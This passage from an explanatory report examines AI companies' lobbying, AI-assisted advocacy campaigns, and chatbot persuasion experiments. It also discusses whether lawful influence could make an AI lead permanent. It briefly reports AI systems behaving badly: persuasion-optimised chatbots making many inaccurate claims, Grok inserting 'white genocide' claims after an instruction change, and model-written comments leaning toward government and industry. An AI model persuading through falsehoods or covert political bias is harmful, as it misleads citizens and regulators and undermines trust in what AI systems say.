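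Huang's lobbying plausibly contributed to Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China. Huang had argued for such sales all year, and he met Trump five days before the announcement. But Trump might have approved them anyway, because he likes deals in which the government takes a share and Sacks was also advising him to allow more exports. Records of what the Commerce Department recommended before the 3 December meeting would help to show how much Huang influenced the decision. The Senate Banking Committee wants Lutnick to testify on 17 December 2026 and has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.

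## AI tools for lobbying, public comments and persuasion

AI makes advocacy cheaper, and chatbots can change people's political opinions in experiments, but there is little evidence so far that either helps AI companies more than anyone else. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality regulator voted down rules to discourage gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them through a company that sells AI tools for advocacy. AI companies had no known part in that campaign, and anyone can buy similar tools. AI companies' clearest advantage over other lobbyists on AI rules is still their knowledge of their own models.

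### The emails to the air-quality board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. People could still have bought gas heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*).

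Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick, which calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its own database in two rounds and made it easy for them to email the board, which usually gets fewer than ten comments on an item. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that Klink would not say who paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

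Some of the emails made the agency's staff suspicious. One thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, who all said they had sent nothing.

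These replies suggest that some of the emails were unauthorised, but they don't show how many. Even if the five people who answered the staff were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who learns of an email they never wrote has more reason to reply. The campaign could have reached its total honestly, since 20,000 emails is only one for every 25 people contacted.

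It is also unclear how the campaign used AI, if it did. CiviClick's chief executive says the company offers clients AI to personalise messages but did not use it in this campaign. California legislators and local governments have nonetheless cited the campaign as a case in which AI generated 20,000 comments. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent.

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. If the emails changed two members' votes, they determined the outcome. But board members had other reasons to vote no. Nearly 40 local governments opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, and many residents at the meeting were worried about the cost.

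### Detecting fake commenters

Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) cites a newspaper's finding that at least ten emails about air-pollution rules there used people's names without their consent. They came through Speak4, another platform with AI features. (The Sierra Club supported the Southern California rules.)

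The British government handled a much larger flood of responses better. In October 2023 it received 118,756 responses to a consultation that covered restrictions on disposable vapes. According to a report on a University of Edinburgh study, quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), the health department identified 76% of the responses as fraudulent. Almost all of these opposed the restrictions, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. If officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be roughly 19%. The bots behind the fraudulent responses mostly answered multiple-choice questions, which doesn't require advanced AI.

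California has since passed a law against AI-generated impersonation, SB 1159, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that someone contacted a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. This exception matters because AI can help people who find it hard to take part, including people with disabilities, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) points out.

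Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version of the bill, saying it would create barriers to participation and do little about fraud. Their objection about fraud had some merit. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that an earlier California law requires AI developers to provide, but those tools are for images, audio and video, not written comments. The new ban also doesn't cover forged emails written without AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, SB 1159 would not have applied to its campaign even if some of the emails were forged.

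### Whether comments change rules

A flood of emails should matter less in federal rulemaking, where agencies have to consider arguments instead of counting votes. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) tested this on 36 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rulemakings. The study split each proposed rule into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and checked which ones the agency later revised.

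The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The agency revised obligations that drew opposition about as often as those that drew support, and most of the obligations it revised had drawn no comments. A mass campaign against one clause might therefore have achieved little at the EPA. The Southern California board includes elected politicians, who have more reason to care how many people write to them.

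If a final rule cited a comment from Google, the citation would be weak evidence that Google had influenced the rule, although companies often point to an agency's discussion of their comments as a sign that it listened. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. As Tran and colleagues summarise the study, agencies often cite comments that they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

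In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture of commenters' influence. They collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies and used language models to match them to the text of rules. When an agency modified a provision, it adopted wording from about 11% of the comments on it, compared with 26% for newly added provisions. This doesn't contradict Love, because the percentages exclude provisions that agencies left unchanged, which outnumbered modified ones by more than six to one.

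### Who informs the regulators of AI

In Tran and colleagues' study of federal AI dockets, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles roughly eight times as often as businesses did.

However, the comparison understates what the whole industry supplies, because trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did. A developer can therefore submit a short letter about its own products and leave the legal argument to its trade association.

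The study also looked for organisations that cite themselves, since a company could try to fill the record with its own research. Businesses did not cite themselves more than others did. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55% of the self-citations, and these included civil society groups and universities as well as companies.

These results count against information capture through comments alone. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry claims were mainly about economic costs and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal authority, both of which agencies are obliged to address. They think this supports the theory, but it shows only that businesses and their lawyers know which arguments an agency must answer, not that they overwhelm the agency or get the rule they want.

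Information capture could still happen if companies control the facts that regulators need. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Similarly, *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. If an agency wants to know how often a frontier model helps users with dangerous requests, the model's developer has the best data and can choose how much to share. Rival commenters wouldn't have those data, even with an excellent AI writing tool.

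For other kinds of comment, AI should narrow the gap between rich and poor groups. A tenants' association that could never afford a lawyer can now file a detailed legal analysis of a rule on screening software. But agencies have to consider every submission, so a flood of inexpensive analyses could overwhelm them as much as costly ones from a few companies.

### Agencies that use AI to read comments

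Agencies already struggle with the volume of public comments. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a federal air-quality standard for fine particles. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

Spangher and colleagues write that federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI of all kinds, and that at least seven agencies use it to help analyse public comments. Caputo argues that AI could help agencies work through large numbers of comments and help courts and Congress check the agencies' reasoning. In return, agencies would have to document what each system is for and how they tested it.

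A sorting tool affects which comments a person reads. Suppose 5,000 people write about the cost of a rule, and one of them is an engineer who has noticed that the rule would disable a safety device. If the software files all 5,000 comments under "cost" and gives staff a one-page summary, they may never see the engineer's point. Well-funded commenters could also run drafts through similar software until their argument appears in the summary. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has done this.

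Comments written by AI models may favour some interest groups over others. Spangher and colleagues had five models comment on 558 proposed rules and compared these comments with ones people had written. Where a model and a person addressed the same point, most of the models agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labour unions. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%. The range was narrower for the more capable GPT-5, from 68% for industry to 61% for unions. Human commenters also agreed with unions less than with other groups, but the gap was smaller than for the models.

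These models date from 2024 and 2025, and writing comments is a different task from sorting them. The results are a good reason to test sorting tools for bias, but they don't show that the tools agencies use are biased.

Agencies also buy AI from companies they may have to regulate. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. An agency that used a developer's model to sort comments on a rule for AI developers would have a conflict of interest, even if the model treated every comment fairly. The agency could reduce the risk by comparing the results with those of a competitor's model and having staff read a random sample of the comments.

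### What AI can do for a lobbyist

John Nay, then at Stanford, ran an early test of automated lobbying in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). A version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 read summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of companies, and judged whether each bill was relevant to a company. If it was, the model drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. The model's judgments of relevance were correct about 75% of the time, barely better than the roughly 71% it would have scored by calling every bill irrelevant, though an earlier version had scored only 52%. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone.

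Current models can read a whole bill, compare it with existing law, propose replacement wording and explain whom it would help. Companies such as FiscalNote and Quorum sell software that tracks bills and uses AI to summarise them. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object, ranks those grounds by likely impact, and writes letters to officials and speeches for committee meetings. Two residents founded it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home.

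The running costs are small. Suppose a trade association has a model read 150,000 state and federal bills in a year. If each bill is 10,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word) and the model costs $3 per million tokens, the total is:

150,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $3 = $4,500

Many campaign groups could afford that. Until recently, following every state legislature took a large staff, which gave rich industries an advantage.

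Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier warned in 2023 that AI could help lobbyists find small amendments that are worth a lot to a client and that few people would notice. According to Culpepper's theory, companies already do best on such details. But legislative staff and campaigners can use the same models to check each new draft for suspicious changes, which is especially useful when a 1,000-page bill appears the night before a vote. Lobbyists still have the easier job because they know which change they want, while the people checking have to look for anything that might be wrong.

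AI can also write a different letter to every legislator, based on their votes, speeches and district. In a 2020 experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators emails written by either people or GPT-3. The legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often. A reply is much weaker evidence of influence than a vote, and legislators may respond differently now that they know AI can write such letters. If they stop trusting letters from strangers, they will probably rely more on people they already know. That would help rich companies, which can afford to hire legislators' former colleagues.

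### Experiments on persuasion

Lobbyists also try to influence politicians by changing what voters think. In December 2025 two large studies tested whether chatbots could do this.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, testing 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants typically chatted with a model for about nine minutes and rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month.

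Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Telling it to pack the conversation with information also made it much more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and nearly a third of the claims from the most persuasive version were inaccurate.

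Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*.

| Election | Participants | Effect on voters who favoured the other side, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | About 4 points toward Kamala Harris, or 1.5 toward Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

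The American effects were smaller, perhaps because most voters already had firm opinions about Trump. Even so, the shift toward Harris was several times larger than the usual effect of a television advertisement.

The participants were paid to take part, whereas a real campaign has to find people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot. If a chatbot moved people by 10 points but only one voter in 50 would talk to it, its average effect across all voters would be 0.2 points. An advertisement that moved viewers by half a point but reached half of all voters would have a larger average effect, 0.25 points. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side.

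In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025), Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. But they thought a campaign could expand ordinary methods much more easily. On these figures, a chatbot would be a useful addition to a campaign but far less powerful than the laboratory results suggest.

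Changing opinions about AI regulation might not change many votes either, because voters consider many other issues more important.

### What AI companies have that others lack

AI companies could have an advantage because they can use their best models before anyone else. Early access may help with difficult work, such as finding a loophole in a long bill, but the head start ends when the company releases the model or a competitor catches up. The head start matters less for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models.

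Cheap computing is even less of an advantage if AI can read every bill in the country for a few thousand dollars. It would matter more if a company had thousands of AI agents spend weeks on one law, testing possible wordings and the objections to each.

User data could show a company what its customers worry about and who might support its position. The small effect of personalisation in the *Science* experiments suggests that such data would make a chatbot's arguments only slightly more persuasive. The data may be more useful for choosing whom to contact, as CiviClick's database was in California. But mobilising users can provoke a backlash. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. The calls overwhelmed some offices, and the committee considering the bill approved it 50 to 0 the same day.

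AI companies' most worrying advantage is control over their own chatbots. A company that changed how its chatbot answered questions about AI laws would already have an audience, because people use the chatbot every day. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The incident shows how easily one person can spread a political message through a chatbot, but users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. A slight bias in answers about preemption or safety audits would be much harder to spot. Researchers could look for one by regularly asking each company's chatbot the same questions about bills that the company supports or opposes.

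There seems to be no public evidence that an AI company has lobbied for AI laws using an unreleased model, its users' conversations or its chatbot's answers. This is only weak reassurance, because federal lobbying reports do not show what tools a company used.

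## Whether lawful influence could make an AI lead permanent

Several writers worry that AI companies will use their profits to win favourable policies, and use those policies to earn more, until nobody can catch up with them or restrain them. Lawful influence could help a leading company stay ahead for longer, but evidence from other industries suggests that lobbying adds too little to profits to keep it ahead forever. The case for a permanent lead becomes much stronger if AI replaces most human work, which has not happened yet. A more immediate risk is that companies delay a rule for a few years and something irreversible happens in the meantime.

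### The argument in four steps

1. AI earns very large profits for a few companies.
2. The companies spend some of those profits on influencing policy.
3. The resulting policies protect or increase their profits, which pay for more influence.
4. AI replaces human labour, so the workers and voters who might have resisted lose economic power.

The first three steps form a loop, and the fourth weakens the people who could break it.

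In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) defend step 1. They argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. They also warn that leading developers might lobby to keep new competitors out, which supports step 3.

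Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of the loop in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that companies that replace people with AI grow richer, use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and grow richer again as a result. Nobody has to plan this, because each company is only pursuing its own profits. They also defend step 4, but they worry less about a few companies ruling everyone else than about people losing control to AI systems, which could eventually happen to the companies' owners too.

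*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) concentrates on steps 1 and 4. Drago and Laine expect AI developers to become "the new rentiers", collecting a charge on work throughout the economy, but they say little about lobbying. They also describe how a lead could last without help from policy. Rich companies often lose to start-ups today because talented people are scarce and hard to recruit. If a company could copy its best AI researcher as many times as it could afford, the richest companies would have the most talent, and those who were rich when AI replaced labour might stay ahead permanently.

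*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, defends steps 1 and 4 and touches on step 2. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, the government would have less reason to serve its citizens, and lobbying could further distort elections. But the paper treats this as one danger among several. Others, such as a military coup carried out with AI, don't involve lawful influence.

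### When the loop compounds

Suppose that AI companies earn $100 billion a year before political spending and spend 1% of it on influence. Each dollar wins policies that add $5 to their profits in the next year and every year after that. If nothing else changes:

next year's profit = this year's profit × (1 + 0.01 × 5)

Profits then grow by 5% a year and double in just over 14 years. The table compares this with three less favourable cases.

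| Assumption | Profit after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains last and returns never fall | $105 billion | $128 billion | $163 billion | None |
| Companies lose a fifth of their earlier gains each year | $105 billion | $119 billion | $127 billion | $133 billion |
| Returns fall to zero as total gains approach $50 billion a year | $105 billion | $122 billion | $136 billion | $150 billion |
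| Opponents cancel all the influence | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

In the second case, new governments repeal some of the favourable policies and courts strike down others. The loop can compound without limit only if new gains, as a percentage of profits, at least match the percentage of old gains lost. Here new gains are 5% of profits and 20% of old gains are lost, so growth stops. In the third case, companies win the easiest and most valuable changes first, so each further dollar buys less.

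Even the less favourable cases assume that each dollar spent brings in $5 a year, far more than most research supports. Kang's study of energy lobbying implies that a dollar brought in about $2.40 in total. If that arrived as 24 cents a year over ten years, the loop would raise profits by only about 2% in a decade.

Companies also spend much less than 1% of their profits on influence. Nvidia spent about $30 million on its 2025 federal lobbying and its gift for the White House ballroom combined, less than 0.1% of its profit in a single quarter of that year.

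AI policies could be worth much more than energy policies. An exemption that saves the industry 1% of its revenue becomes ten times as valuable if revenue grows tenfold, but persuading a legislator may not cost ten times as much. Returns on lobbying could therefore rise as the industry grows.

But the industry's opponents would also have more at stake. Dickinson quotes the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1983 that groups can expand their political influence by spending time and money on it. In Becker's theory, the groups that lose from a policy can do this too, and they push back harder as their losses grow. Pushing back works better when the losers are other companies than when they are millions of consumers, as Olson's argument predicts.

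### What AI companies could afford

AI companies could afford to spend far more on elections than they do.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI super PACs' spending on the 2026 congressional elections | $79 million |
| Money raised by all House and Senate candidates for 2026 | $3.56 billion |
| Outside groups' spending on the 2026 House and Senate races | $3.69 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | about $13 billion |
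| All spending on the 2024 federal elections | $15.9 billion |
| Nvidia's profit from August to October 2025 | about $32 billion |
| Planned investment in Stargate, a US data centre project | $500 billion |

The candidates' total comes from USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* (2026), the figure for outside groups from Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), and the 2024 total from PBS's *The cost of this election* (2024). Drago and Laine give the Stargate figure, which is a plan and not money already spent. (A larger number for 2026, the $12 billion in Greenwood (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle*, covers political advertising in state races as well.)

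In one quarter, Nvidia earned about twice the total spending on the 2024 federal elections, including the presidential race. It earned as much in about ten days as all House and Senate candidates raised for 2026. OpenAI was still losing money in 2025, so its revenue is a poor guide to how much it could spend on politics.

These comparisons show that the largest AI companies have the money to spend more on politics, which weakens step 2. If lack of money were the limit, Nvidia would already be spending billions on elections. It probably spends so little because it doesn't expect more to help, or because it fears a backlash. Higher profits would not change either reason, so spending on influence may not rise with profits as the loop requires.

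A company might also deter legislators without spending its wealth, if they knew it could put $1 billion into the next election. The AI super PACs have had limited success at deterrence, but they have never made a threat on that scale, so their record is weak evidence of whether such a threat would work.

### Rivals and other industries

Competition between AI companies limits the profits in step 1. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does an employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee, who must therefore cost at least $50,000. A monopolist that could run the system for $10,000 could charge almost $50,000 and keep most of the difference. If three companies sold equally good systems, they would push the price down toward $10,000, and most of the savings would go to employers and their customers.

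Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, even if the frontier became concentrated. In 2023 they described OpenAI as the clear market leader, but Anthropic and Google now compete with it for the lead. A market that tends toward monopoly can take a long time to become one, or never become one.

AI companies also want different policies. They have paid for rival super PACs, and Nvidia opposed a chip export bill that Anthropic and Microsoft supported. When companies disagree, some of their spending cancels out. A policy that helps the whole industry does little to preserve any one company's lead, since its rivals benefit too.

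But companies that disagree about one policy may unite on another. For example, *Position* (2026) recommends a tax on the tokens that AI models process. Every developer would pay it, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have a shared reason to oppose it, whatever they thought about safety audits. If the market narrowed to two or three companies, they could also coordinate more easily, and rivalry would protect the public less.

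Other industries have money and interests of their own. Employers that buy AI want it cheap, so they would have good reason to oppose a law that protected a monopoly. But they might side with developers against a token tax, because developers would pass some of the cost on to them. The 25 largest individual donors to outside groups in the 2026 congressional races gave at least $1.03 billion, according to Semblen. That is 13 times what the AI super PACs spent, although some of the donors may also have AI investments.

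### Voters and governments

*Big Money Breaks Records, Boosts GOP* (Vandewalker, 2026) describes record election spending alongside public outrage over corruption. More spending by AI companies could add to that outrage and make the companies' support a liability for the politicians they help. The companies could also lose their gains when another party takes power, particularly gains that depend on one president's orders.

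On Culpepper's theory, a backlash is less likely to affect technical details such as the definition of a reportable incident. Companies could also use their own models to persuade voters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

New governments do not automatically undo old policies, either. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy has an advantage, which makes a favourable law hard to win but easier to keep. This would reduce the yearly losses in the second row of the loop table.

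Governments have powerful tools that do not depend on election money, such as taxing companies, blocking mergers, withholding export licences and breaking up monopolies. AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century and had about a million employees, but the Justice Department sued it in 1974 and the company was broken up in 1984. Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may need to regulate the leading AI developers much like public utilities.

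A government may hesitate to use these tools if it shares in the profits. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian companies, argues that politicians grant some companies privileges that create artificial scarcity, which lets those companies charge more. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, a law that cut their profits would also cut the government's budget.

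### Whether people without jobs would lose power

Step 4 has the most serious consequences. It also has the least direct evidence, because no country has yet replaced most of its workers. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century. Governments rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives officials a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. If AI did this work, strikes and refusals to cooperate would lose much of their force.

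The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI replaced workers, they would expect the corporate share to rise toward those levels.

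But oil states have treated their citizens very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had long-serving autocrats and similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand in 2010. *Position* is therefore wrong to say that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty.

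One explanation for Oman's generosity is that its rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. They find more hope in a study showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with relatively strong democracies did not. Norway, for example, had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen. This suggests that democracies could survive step 4 if their institutions were still strong when it began.

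Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most don't work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their benefits because pensioners vote. Unemployed people would keep their votes too. The comparison is imperfect, since today's workers expect to become pensioners and so have their own reason to protect those benefits. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if governments supported people with money from AI, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

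Large job losses could also interrupt the loop. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. If millions of people lost their incomes, many companies would lose customers and governments might face unrest, either of which could slow investment in AI.

### Temporary influence with permanent effects

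Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how easily each could be reversed. AI company influence is in the most reversible group. The least reversible group includes developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, because nobody can reliably prove that every copy has been deleted.

A company could therefore do lasting harm without holding power for long. Suppose lobbying delays a ban on publishing dangerous models by two years, until a new Congress passes it. By then, thousands of people may already have downloaded a model whose publication the ban would have prevented.

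A short delay in regulation could also affect which company leads. 80,000 Hours describes how the first developer to automate AI research might extend its lead over competitors, as each generation of AI helped to build a better one. If that happened, two years without restrictions could matter more than decades of ordinary lobbying. But 80,000 Hours accepts that this feedback effect may be weak, in which case competitors could catch up and governments would have time to pass the delayed rule.
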